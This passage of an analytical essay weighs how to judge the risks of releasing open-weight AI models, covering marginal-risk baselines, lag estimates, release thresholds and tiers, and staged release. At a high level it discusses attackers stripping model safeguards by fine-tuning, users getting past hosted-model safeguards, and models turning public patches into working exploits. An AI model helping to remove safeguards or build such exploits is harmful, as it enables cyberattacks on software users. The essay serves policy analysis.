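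| Uncertainty and assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools | Abuse can move to anonymous or encrypted platforms |
| Marginal risk in early 2024 | Low | Considerable |

They also checked seven published studies of misuse and found that six left out or only partly covered some of the steps. They concluded that none of those six was enough to show that open models had increased the risk to society, but they did not conclude that the studies were wrong.

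The low rating for software flaws is out of date. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page listing work by a research group that tracks AI progress, includes an October 2026 experiment with Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3. The model turned security fixes for the Firefox browser, which were public but had not yet reached users, into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. There was also a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures that month, which Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, described as the moment when the cyber risks of AI models began to materialise. Neither development shows how much of the danger comes from open weights, since closed models can find flaws too. Even so, an assessment of marginal risk should state when it was made, because it can go out of date.

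The US government adopted the test in July 2024, in a report on powerful models with widely available weights that an executive order had called for. NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications and information agency, published the report. Commenters including Meta, Mozilla and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had urged the agency to consider marginal risk. NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater with open weights than with closed ones, greater than the risk from other technologies such as search engines, and greater than the risk from weights already in circulation.

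NTIA admitted that this was difficult to apply, because researchers mostly study models that developers have already released. Evidence that would justify restricting a model might therefore arrive only after its weights were public. In the accompanying fact sheet, NTIA (2024) recommended that the government monitor open models but not mandate restrictions. By January 2025, the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a high-level consensus that openness should be judged by its marginal risk.

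### The argument for releasing

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Adversaries can already get an equivalent capability.
2. They would use it if the developer withheld the new model.
3. Therefore, releasing the new model adds little harm.

Models with equal test scores do not necessarily offer equivalent capabilities. A closed model and a downloadable one might solve the same number of hacking tasks, but only the closed model's developer can monitor and ban users, so the two are not equivalent for an attacker who expects to be caught.

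Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are safe. Users get past the safeguards on hosted services. Monitors also have to distinguish security testers from criminals, because looking for software flaws is often legitimate work. A hosted service that catches hardly any abuse poses nearly as much risk as a downloadable model, and the risk falls as it catches more.

Price matters too. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the cost of hacking tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. At the developers' advertised prices, a task cost $12.50 with Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro, so an attacker with a fixed budget could make about 45 times as many attempts with the DeepSeek model. The gap was smaller between Claude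 Opus 4.6, at $15.17, and GLM-5.2, at $6.12.

A model's size also limits who can use it. The largest open models need expensive hardware, so in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Concordia AI and Z.ai expect the risk from them to be concentrated among well-resourced attackers. But a professional team can weaken that protection by removing a model's safeguards and republishing it for people who lack the skill to do so. Small models also improve quickly. In August 2025, Epoch AI reported that models that fit on a consumer graphics card match the best models' performance within a year or less. Releasing a small model could therefore add risk even if a much larger open model with the same abilities were already available.

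The fake images show why customisation matters. People could already make such images in Photoshop, but it took skill. Once somebody has fine-tuned an open image model to depict a particular person, others can use it with very little skill, which means far more people can make them.

The second premise, that adversaries would switch to an existing model, depends on who the adversaries are. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* proposes describing them by technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, operational infrastructure, money and time. A state agency with its own hackers and servers has plenty of alternatives to any one model, while a lone novice may have only a hosted chatbot that requires an account.

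Suppose 100 people want help with an attack, and a new open model would be no more useful to them than a closed model that is already available. Thirty don't try the closed model because they would have to give their names. The other 70 try it, and the company blocks 40 of them, so 30 people get help. If the open model is released, all 100 can get help, although the best available capability has not changed.

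If the existing alternative were another open-weight model of similar price and size, all 100 would already have had access to it, and the new release would add very little. The argument is therefore much stronger when a developer points to models people can already download than when it points to a closed service. However, Casper and colleagues wrote in 2026 that it was still unclear how much more risk open-weight models would pose than closed ones.

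### Choosing the baseline

The baseline is the set of existing models and tools that assessors compare a release with. Suppose a new open-weight model solves 40 of 100 hacking tasks once someone has removed its safeguards. With the invented scores below, whether the model looks alarming or harmless depends on the baseline.

| Baseline | Tasks solved | New model's difference |
|---|---|---|
| A person with a search engine and ordinary tools | 10 | +30 |
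| The best closed model, used through its public service | 15 | +25 |
| The best open-weight model, safeguards removed | 36 | +4 |
| The best closed model in its developer's laboratory, safeguards removed | 60 | −20 |

A developer that chooses its own baseline can choose the one that makes its model look safest. Comparison with the laboratory version of a closed model is the least informative about misuse, because no outsider can use that version unless someone steals it. A careful assessment would report how the new model compares with the best open-weight model, which shows what it adds to what attackers can download today, and with ordinary tools, which shows how far AI as a whole has raised the danger.

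Concordia AI and Z.ai's framework uses the best closed models as the reference point for how much scrutiny a release needs. If an open-weight model exceeds them, the two companies recommend the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring after release. A model that equals them needs standardised tests, and one well below them needs only simplified evaluation and industry self-governance. This sensibly concentrates effort on a few models. But the best closed models keep improving, so a developer could publish a more dangerous model than last year's and still qualify for lighter testing. The framework also includes fixed red lines and periodic reviews of cumulative trends by developers, which would catch some of these cases.

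### When small additions accumulate

If the baseline includes every earlier release, it rises with each new one. For example, suppose the risk starts at 1% a year and a rule lets each release add up to 5% of the current level. If every release adds the full 5%, the risk after *n* releases is 1% × 1.05ⁿ a year.

| Releases so far | Yearly risk | Added by the latest release (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
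| 0 | 1.00% | – |
| 1 | 1.05% | 0.05 |
| 4 | 1.22% | 0.06 |
| 5 | 1.28% | 0.06 |
| 10 | 1.63% | 0.08 |
| 20 | 2.65% | 0.13 |

The risk has more than doubled even though every developer has obeyed the rule. Compounding explains only part of the increase, since twenty releases that each added a flat 0.05 percentage points would still raise the risk from 1% to 2%. The larger problem is that nobody compares the latest level of risk with the original one.

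A fixed cap would force that comparison. A cap set 25% above the original level would limit the risk to 1.25%. The fourth release would pass, bringing the risk to about 1.22%, but the cap would block the fifth, which would raise it to about 1.28%. Fixed capability thresholds, the main alternative to judging marginal risk, work in a similar way.

A cap can seem unfair to the fifth developer, whose model adds hardly more risk than the first one did. It also requires someone to estimate the total risk to within a few hundredths of a percentage point, which nobody can currently do. The total in the example is the most that the rule would allow, and the actual total may be far lower. The risks from similar models overlap, so a second model may add almost nothing, and defenders may reduce the risk between releases.

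Bengio and colleagues warn in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that successive releases can substantially increase total risk even if the marginal risk of each one appears acceptable. They don't estimate how quickly this is happening. They still present marginal risk as one possible approach, but call it complex in practice because a release's later effects depend heavily on context.

#### If someone else will release it anyway

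Supporters of open release can reply that withholding a model achieves little if a competitor is about to publish an equally capable one. Researchers, companies and hospitals would lose the benefits of the first model in the meantime, and attackers would soon have the capability anyway. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their six steps do not weigh these benefits against the risks or account for the harms of not releasing a model, so a low or high marginal risk alone cannot settle the decision.

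This reply is persuasive when a developer is acting alone and a competitor's weights really are about to be released. It is less persuasive when several developers use it about each other. Suppose two companies have equally dangerous models and nobody else has anything similar. Publishing one model raises the yearly risk from 1% to 1.3%, and publishing the second adds no further risk because it can't do anything the first can't. Each company expects the other to publish, so each calculates that its own release adds no risk. Both publish, and neither assessment includes the 0.3-point increase they caused together. A standard that bound both companies could have prevented that increase.

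Delaying a release may also be valuable. AISI treats the time between the release of a closed model and that of an equally capable open one as a chance for defenders to prepare. A few months could be enough to patch a lot of important software, but probably not to develop and stockpile a new vaccine. So the value of a delay depends on the threat as well as on how soon competitors will catch up.

### How far open models trail closed ones

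Most published measurements of the baseline estimate how long ago the best closed models performed as well as the best open ones do now. NTIA wanted the government to track this lag, according to the Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a summary of the agency's 2024 report.

Several groups have since published estimates. Epoch AI measures general ability, and its *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) uses a separate index for hacking. AISI also measures hacking. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro on a suite of benchmarks. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days open models took to reach closed models' earlier scores.

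| Source | Date | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability, average since January 2023 | 3 months |
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro on a suite of benchmarks | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking by GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking by GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
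| Raschka | December 2026 | Benchmark scores of Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Benchmark scores of Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

These figures do not form a trend, because the groups used different tests and different rules for deciding when an open model had caught up.

#### Epoch AI's method

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the open-weight model with the highest score so far and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months.

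"Not significantly better" is a lenient standard. Epoch AI repeatedly resampled the benchmark results, recalculated the scores, and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of these trials. When Epoch AI instead required the open model's main score to be higher, the average lag grew to six months.

Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, shows why the rule matters. Released in April 2026, it scored 151.6, which is higher than OpenAI's GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) but lower than Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). The margins of error for Kimi and Gemini overlap by several points, so whether Kimi had caught up with Gemini depends on how much certainty one requires.

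Epoch AI thinks its estimate may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively for the public ones. The leading closed developers also keep some of their strongest models unreleased. Those models matter for measuring technical progress, but much less for marginal risk, since attackers can't use them.

#### AISI's tests of hacking

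In one of its two kinds of test, AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or breaking weak encryption. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also tested models on longer attacks against simulated networks. One attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not among the best models at hacking even when it was new. AISI considers this comparison weaker evidence than the short tasks because it had fewer simulated networks to test on. The networks also lacked active defenders,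 so success on them does not show that a model could break into a well-protected company.

In AISI's internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it did not try to get the best performance out of them. CAISI also judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking when it came out.

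#### One model, several lags

Estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro trails the best models vary with the method. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, DeepSeek itself estimated that V4 was three to six months behind. V4 Pro was five months behind on AISI's short hacking tasks, further behind on its simulated networks, and about eight months behind on CAISI's broader tests. DeepSeek had an obvious interest in a small number, but even the two government institutes got different results. Someone could therefore cite a respectable source for calling the model either nearly level with the best or well behind them.

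#### A steady lag with rising capability

Even a reliable lag wouldn't measure marginal risk, because it shows how old the open models' abilities are, not how dangerous those abilities have become. In spring 2026, AISI saw some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen, from the closed models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In July it cautioned that its estimate could not predict whether open models would make the same jumps.

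Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and its weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, reports that the model matched a closed Anthropic model from June on three new simulated networks with stronger security. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network. AISI concluded that open models had become better at hacking but still lagged closed models by about as much as before.

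Such a release would be the first model with that level of ability that anyone could download and run without supervision. A developer could accurately describe it as several months behind the best closed models, but for defenders, its availability is more important than that lag.

### What a shared baseline list would settle

Developers could compare each release against a common list of models and tools, maintained by someone other than the developer seeking the release. The tools should include search engines and ordinary hacking tools. For each model, the list would need to give the exact version, running cost, hardware requirements and how people can get access to it. Testers would use the same attacks on every open-weight model before scoring it. They would test closed models through their public services, with the safeguards on, because most attackers would have to use them that way.

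A shared standard that required the same reference models for every comparison would settle whether an equivalent capability really is available, and to whom. Testers would fine-tune each competing model once, and every developer could use the scores. This would spare developers work that OpenAI lacked the capacity to do for gpt-oss. It would also make DeepSeek's estimate of its own lag easier to compare with those of the two government institutes.

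If the list's managers added every new release, a careless developer could publish a dangerous model, and every later developer could point to it as part of the baseline. Removing that model from the list would be dishonest, because people would still have the weights. NTIA warned in 2024 that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another one.

Keeping an unchanged copy of the list from a fixed date would help. Developers would compare each model with both what is available now and what was available then. In the hypothetical series of releases above, the fifth developer would have to report that its model raised the risk 5% above the current level and left it 28% above the original one. Someone would still have to decide how far the risk may rise above the original level.

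## Risk thresholds and release tiers

A fixed threshold is a limit on a model's capabilities or risk, set before anyone tests the model. It stays the same whatever other developers have released. For example, a model that gives novices enough help to meet OpenAI's High threshold for biology counts as High even if ten other models could give the same help.

If ten models that exceed a fixed risk threshold can already be downloaded, a marginal-risk comparison would allow the release of an eleventh because it adds almost no risk. A fixed threshold would block it, even though attackers could download one of the other ten. This is the main drawback of fixed thresholds, but they keep the permitted level of risk from rising as small additions accumulate.

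Developers can combine the two methods. One safety framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) covers only harms that are "net new", meaning that nobody could cause them at the same scale or cost using tools from around 2021 without frontier AI (the most capable models of the day). This still compares risks, but against a fixed baseline, so a developer can't justify a release by pointing to last year's models.

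Thresholds cover only the dangers their writers thought of. The same review gave one framework 0% for identifying unknown risks because its developer described no procedure for finding new kinds of danger before deployment.

Many frameworks set two risk thresholds. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) describes red lines, at which a developer must pause and reassess, and suggests that developers could draw separate ones for open-sourcing a model. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) proposed a yellow line below the red one as an early warning. Models under the yellow line would need only basic testing. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), Shanghai AI Laboratory applied both lines to existing models and found that none had crossed a red line. None had crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks either, but those results date from July 2025, before the UK's AI Security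 Institute saw a jump in hacking ability the following spring.

### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

Concordia AI and Z.ai published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* in November 2026. It covers open-weight models whose dangerous abilities approach or match those of frontier models. The framework takes its red and yellow lines from an earlier companion document by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, and adapts them to models whose weights will be public. The lines cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, mass persuasion and loss of control.

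Deployment environment means where people use the model and under what oversight. A company that hosts a model can impose the same conditions on every customer. Once the weights are public, the model might run in a hospital, in a hobby project or on a criminal's server, under different laws and with nobody enforcing any conditions. Concordia AI and Z.ai therefore want closer scrutiny to start at lower test scores for open-weight models than for hosted ones.

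Threat source means whoever or whatever might cause the harm, including accidents and faults in the model. The framework divides people who might misuse a model into four groups:

- ordinary users, who rely on published tricks and ready-made tools
- skilled developers, who can fine-tune a model on a single machine
- professional teams, who can retrain it fully and build agents around it
- well-resourced actors, whose money, data and expertise are comparable to a developer's.

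Publishing the weights gives all four groups access at once.

Enabling capability is the model's worst-case capability, assuming a well-resourced attacker. Assessors should look especially at bottleneck capabilities, which most directly determine whether an attack can succeed. For example, an amateur may find the theory of growing a virus in a textbook but not know why a culture has died. A model that can diagnose the failure would then help that person more than one that can only explain the theory.

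Societal resilience is how well a society can withstand and recover from harm. It is higher if companies that make DNA to order screen their customers' requests, or if software owners patch flaws quickly.

A release crosses the threshold when the first three dimensions together exceed what society can absorb. The same model could therefore be too dangerous to publish this year but acceptable in two years, if defences improve. Concordia AI and Z.ai recommend deciding this by a "holistic judgment" of all four dimensions together, without a separate test for each.

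The framework refers to the resilience of the "receiving society", which is hard to apply to a file that anyone in the world can download. A country with excellent DNA screening would still suffer from a pandemic that began in a country with none. For threats that cross borders, an assessor should probably consider the least prepared countries, but the framework doesn't specify this.

The assessment puts the model in one of three zones:

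| Zone | Level of risk | What the developer may do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even for uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned versions | Publish the weights with documentation, and watch for reports of harm |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with mitigation | Release in stages, limit access to vetted researchers or particular uses, or host the model while considering whether to publish |
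| Red | Unacceptable | Suspend or postpone release until a new evaluation |

The rules for open weights differ most from those for hosted models in the yellow zone. For hosted models in this zone, the companion document relies on identity checks, filters and oversight of how customers use the model. A developer loses all of these once it publishes the weights, so the main protection left is control over who gets the model and when. For example, Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners before it published the weights.

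If new evidence puts a published model in the red zone, its developer can't suspend access to the weights, so hosting sites and defenders have to deal with the consequences.

### Whether open weights should face a lower bar

Concordia AI and Z.ai argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A hosted model's safeguards and access controls absorb some of the risk from its dangerous abilities.
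2. Publishing the weights removes those controls and lets more kinds of attacker use and modify the model.
3. The same ability therefore creates more risk in an open-weight model.
4. If both kinds of model face the same limit on risk, the open-weight model needs a lower limit on capability.

How much lower depends on the first premise. Suppose a model with capability *c* would cause harm *h(c)* each year if attackers could use it freely, and that a hosting company's safeguards let a fraction *q* of this harm through. Society tolerates harm up to a limit *L*. The two conditions for release are then:

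hosted model: *q* × *h(c)* ≤ *L*

open-weight model: *h(c)* ≤ *L*

If safeguards let through a fraction *q* of the harm, the hosted model can be 1/*q* times as harmful in attackers' hands as the open-weight model and still pass. That is four times as harmful if safeguards let through a quarter of the harm, but only 1.1 times if they let through 90%, in which case there is little reason to treat the two models differently. Concordia AI and Z.ai acknowledge that the contrast is less clear in practice, since customers have used developers' own fine-tuning services to override the safeguards on hosted models. They don't estimate *q* or say how much lower the threshold should be for open-weight models.

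The second premise is weaker for very large models, at least until somebody offers cheap access to an uncensored copy.

Setting a lower risk threshold for open weights can also mean counting the same risk twice. Concordia AI and Z.ai want assessors to measure what an attacker could do with modified weights, but they also want a lower threshold partly because attackers can modify the weights. The lower threshold makes sense for scores from the released version, which understate the danger. But if a developer has already tested a version fine-tuned for harm, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, the score includes much of the effect of tampering. The remaining reasons for a lower threshold are then wider access and the lack of monitoring.

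A better reason to treat open weights more strictly is that their release can't be reversed. Concordia AI and Z.ai warn that estimates of the remaining risk are more uncertain for open weights, because nobody knows how long the safeguards will last. They cite research in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples broke leading methods of making a model forget dangerous knowledge. A developer that can't correct a mistake needs a larger margin for error, even if its best estimate of the risk is the same as a hosting company's.

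Open weights can also help defenders, which would raise the threshold again. Concordia AI and Z.ai allow for this under societal resilience and suggest a community's safety work could justify higher thresholds over time. That would require defenders to adapt faster than attackers.

### Three other proposals

In a Centre for Future Generations proposal, Özcan and colleagues suggest releasing models more openly the safer they are shown to be. Government safety institutes would lead the development of thresholds and test methods, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. Most models could still be fully open. If a model exceeded the thresholds but had clear scientific value, only credentialed researchers could download it, after applying for access much as they do for UK Biobank's medical data. Other researchers could use the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment,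 without receiving the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any of these tiers, and Özcan and colleagues accept that most of the world would then go without them.

They wanted formal international standards eventually but thought the process too slow for AI, so they turned to the institutes. By their account, Britain's institute was strongly committed to the safety of the most advanced models, Singapore's seemed more interested in particular applications, and the direction of the American one was uncertain. Because their priorities differ, the institutes could easily set different thresholds.

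Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), a group mostly at the University of California, Berkeley, adapted the US standards agency's voluntary guidance for developers of large models in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*. The profile leaves risk thresholds to developers, who each set their own risk tolerance and check it before major decisions. The tolerance should rule out any substantial chance of a catastrophe that the developer has not adequately guarded against.

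Under the profile's rule for open weights, a developer whose model is above, at or near the frontier should first offer the model without releasing its weights. The developer should publish the weights only if no substantial harm emerges over a sufficient period of use and testing, and if it is confident that it can manage the risks. Models above the frontier should get the longest and deepest evaluation. Because the rule's threshold is set relative to other models, it moves whenever they improve.

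*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* proposes that developers state exactly which attackers they have in mind before they test a model. James Zhang wrote it as a master's project at Tsinghua University and posted a revised version in August 2026. He surveyed the published safety policies of twelve developers and found that most were vague about attackers. Several referred to "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors without defining them, and Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attacker at all. The policy of Magic, an American start-up, was unusually exact, describing a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing.

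Zhang's alternative grades an attacker on six attributes, each with four or five tiers. The money tiers, for example, run from under $1,000 to over $10 million. He based them partly on a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. The September 11 attacks cost about $900,000 in today's money. OpenAI imagined an attacker with a seven-figure budget for gpt-oss, which would be in the second-highest tier.

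He gives two examples. One is a radicalised microbiology researcher working alone for several months with almost no money but access to a university laboratory. This person already has much of the relevant knowledge, so testers should find out whether the model helps with planning, and use trained biologists as participants. The other is a gang of five with up to $1 million, rented equipment and a week to work. They know little about their target, so the test should measure whether the model speeds up their research on it. Calling both "moderately capable" would hide the differences that determine what to test.

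Zhang leaves acceptable levels of risk to future work, so a developer could profile its attackers perfectly and still not know whether to publish.

| Proposal | What the assessor measures | Who decides | What happens above the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concordia AI and Z.ai | Capability, attackers and setting, against society's resilience | The developer, with outside audits for the most capable models | Staged or restricted release (yellow); no release (red) |
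| Özcan and colleagues | Demonstrated safety against shared thresholds | Safety institutes lead on the thresholds; developers apply them | Downloads for vetted researchers, sandboxes, or no release |
| Barrett and colleagues | The developer's own risk tolerance, and closeness to the frontier | The developer | Staged release near the frontier; no release if the risk is intolerable |
| Zhang | The attackers that each test represents | The developer writes the profiles; an outside body checks them | No line |

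### Two assessors and one model

Suppose two assessors have to decide whether a developer may publish an invented model called Heron. They agree on all the facts:

- With its safeguards removed, Heron solves 42 of 100 hacking tasks. The best open-weight model solves 40 and the best closed model 60.
- It needs eight expensive processors to run.
- It crosses none of the red lines.
- Large companies usually patch serious flaws within two weeks, but many hospitals take three months.

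| Scheme | First assessor | Second assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Concordia AI and Z.ai | Few attackers can afford to run Heron, and large companies patch quickly. **Green: publish.** | Somebody will rent out an uncensored copy, and hospitals are exposed. **Yellow: vetted partners first.** |
| Berkeley profile | Heron is well behind the best closed model, so it isn't near the frontier. **No staged release needed.** | Heron beats every open-weight model, so it is above the frontier. **Staged release and the deepest testing.** |

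Each assessor could cite the documents to defend their answers. Barrett and colleagues write that comparing an open release with other open models "can be appropriate", which permits the second assessor's reading without requiring it. Concordia AI and Z.ai expect people to reach different conclusions about the same model, depending on their risk tolerance and how the developer plans to release it. Such differences are reasonable in guidance for a single company, but a shared standard is supposed to prevent them.

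Real experts have disagreed in a similar way. Özcan and colleagues compare two reports on AI and biological weapons, one by the US National Academies and one by the research organisation RAND. Both concluded that AI could not yet create a biological threat without considerable human expertise. But the National Academies focused on specialised tools for designing proteins and other biological parts, while RAND looked mainly at general language models and presented the danger as much more urgent.

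Zhang gives an example from finance, where agencies rate companies on their environmental and social records. Researchers compared six major agencies and found that their ratings had correlations of only 0.38 to 0.71, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Differences in which attributes the agencies rated accounted for 38% of the divergence.

A precise vocabulary helps only if people apply it consistently. Zhang describes a microbiology researcher with little experience of AI beyond consumer apps, yet he puts this person in the second tier of technical skill, which he defines as running one's own copy of a model. Another assessor would probably have chosen the first tier.

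### Whether anyone can audit a judgment

Now suppose the rule barred developers from publishing any model that solves more than 35 of these tasks with its safeguards removed. Both assessors would block Heron. An outside auditor could rerun the tests, get a score close to 42 and confirm that the developer had to withhold the weights.

The auditor could verify much less of a holistic judgment. They could check that the developer had considered all four dimensions and recorded its reasons, but would have little basis for rejecting its view that society could absorb the risk. The developer may also have a strong commercial interest in a green result. This is a serious weakness in the Concordia AI and Z.ai framework as a shared standard, and Özcan and colleagues are right to ask for "concrete, testable safety criteria".

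A numerical rule still requires judgment, because somebody has to choose 35 over 30 or 45. A developer can also stay under the limit by testing badly. Zhang points out that two laboratories may appear to measure the same risk while assuming different attackers. A number can leave out something important, such as how quickly hospitals patch their software.

A standard could combine a fixed limit with assessors' judgment. A score above the limit would automatically block publication or trigger an outside review. Assessors could then make the result stricter, but they would need an outside body's agreement to make it more lenient. They could also replace some of the vaguer considerations with measurements, such as the share of serious flaws that organisations patch within 30 days or the share of DNA suppliers that screen their orders. These are imperfect measures of resilience, but they would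 give different assessors the same figures to work from.

### The case against thresholds

Many companies think restrictions on open weights would do more harm than good. On 24 July 2026, 25 companies and organisations, including Meta, Microsoft and Hugging Face, signed an open letter, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). A later copy, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has more than 200 signatories, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon. Many signatories sell chips, computing services or products built on open models, so they have a financial interest, but their arguments still deserve an answer.

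The signatories admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are difficult to trace. They argue that closed models aren't safe by default either, because thieves can breach them, customers can misuse them, and they can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. If everyone relies on a few closed models, they add, each becomes a single point of failure. Since attackers already use advanced AI, defenders need models of comparable ability to find and fix flaws first. The signatories therefore want protections tied to demonstrated harms, and warn that premature restrictions would stifle competition or drive innovation overseas.

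*Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest essay in AI Frontiers, criticises thresholds more directly. It argues that lawmakers, courts and agencies have interpreted acceptable risk in very different ways, and that developers have little to guide them except contested frameworks, opaque thresholds and customs that come mainly from closed developers. Closed developers can comply with rules on acceptable risk by monitoring their users and controlling their weights, but open developers can do neither, so even rules that look neutral favour closed ones. Some rules exempt small or cheap models, but the exemption ends near the frontier, where an open developer may suddenly face liability for what others do with its model.

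The essay predicts "digital feudalism", in which businesses and public agencies must rent essential technology from a few companies and can't inspect or change it. Developers had already shared more than 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models and 140,000 of Meta's Llama. If open models were kept behind the frontier, anyone who needs the best available model couldn't adapt it in this way. Banks can also reduce the danger by blocking suspicious payments, and suppliers can do so by controlling the ingredients of weapons. The essay proposes permitting powerful open models by default and restricting them only on confident evidence of an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures couldn't reduce.

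Heron shows that the complaint about vague thresholds is largely correct, but it supports making thresholds clearer more than it supports having none. Without a shared threshold, each developer still decides how much danger is too much, and outsiders know even less about how it decides.

Closed developers have shaped much of current practice. The companies most prominent in Zhang's survey of safety policies mainly build closed models, while DeepSeek and MiniMax, two major open-weight developers, have mostly not said which attackers they worry about. This can change if open developers also write rules. Z.ai helped write a framework for open weights and still accepted a lower bar for them than for hosted models.

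The argument about concentration is harder to answer. Vetted access would let some outsiders study the most capable models, but the developer or a government would still choose them, and a small company or a poor country might never qualify. Tiers limit this problem by applying only to the few models near the frontier, but those may be the models that matter most for competition. If only careful developers followed a threshold, users might also move to less careful ones.

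Defenders lose less if developers give them early access, but someone has to decide who qualifies. Banks and large software companies would probably get access before a rural hospital or a volunteer who maintains a widely used program. Open release also may not favour defence, because defenders have to guard against every flaw when an attacker needs only one. Zhang cites early polling in which experts increasingly thought AI would favour attackers in the short term.

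The evidence of danger has also grown since August 2025, when the AI Frontiers essay described the advantage that the best models gave bad actors as negligible. GLM-5.3's working attacks on Firefox are one example. Zhang describes a trial from March 2026 in which novices with access to several leading models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity tasks as novices with only a search engine. A fourfold difference is hard to call negligible, although the trial tested knowledge and did not show that anyone could build a weapon.

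The two sides disagree less about testing than their language suggests. The letter's signatories praise rigorous evaluation and want public investment in shared evaluation tools. The essay accepts, if necessary, a requirement that developers get an outside evaluation before release, send the findings to a government institute, and explain the release decision in writing.

They differ mainly over what to do when the tests are inconclusive. Özcan and colleagues would open a model only if there is credible evidence that its risks can be controlled, while the essay proposes restricting it only if there is confident evidence that they can't. Many test results will fall between these two standards. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that even after extensive testing it could not confidently rule out that its closed model Claude Opus 4.6 could help moderately resourced states develop weapons of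 mass destruction. The same month, the machine-learning professor David Krueger told Canadian legislators that existing tests can show a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

If Krueger is right, strictly requiring proof of safety would block every highly capable open model, while strictly requiring proof of danger would allow irreversible releases whenever the evidence was unclear. A standard could set the burden of proof separately for each threat. Defenders can patch software much faster than they can produce a vaccine, so an unclear result on hacking might justify only a short delay, but an unclear result on pandemic viruses is a stronger reason to keep the weights private.

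## Releasing weights in stages

A developer with unclear test results has options between publishing the weights and keeping them private for good. In a staged release, the developer widens access to a model step by step and publishes the weights last, or not at all. OpenAI used the term in 2019 for GPT-2, whose weights it released over nine months, starting with smaller versions of the model. Today the stages usually apply to a single model, and at each stage more people can use it or the same people can do more with it.

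### The steps between closed and open

Thinking Machines proposed a sequence of this kind when it explained its release of Inkling. People learn to defend against capable models by working with them, but every expansion of access also reaches more people who might misuse them. The company therefore wants developers to start with the access they can control most easily. The main steps are roughly these:

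| Step | What the developer can learn | What it still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted defenders use the hosted model | Which flaws the model finds in real systems, and how quickly their owners can fix them | Who has access; filters and monitoring |
| The public uses the hosted model | How people try to misuse it | Filters, monitoring and bans |
| Customers fine-tune the hosted model | What it can do after further training | Monitoring, some safeguards, and the power to revoke access |
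| Vetted researchers study its internals | Why safeguards fail, and how capable the model could become | The choice of researchers, and the weights if they stay on its machines |
| Anyone downloads the weights | Uses and failures that earlier testers missed, if people report them | Almost nothing beyond licence terms |

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to trusted organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing before offering it more widely. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic study (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), reports that these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, said that a single Firefox release fixed 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of the model had helped to identify (quoted in Willison, 2026).

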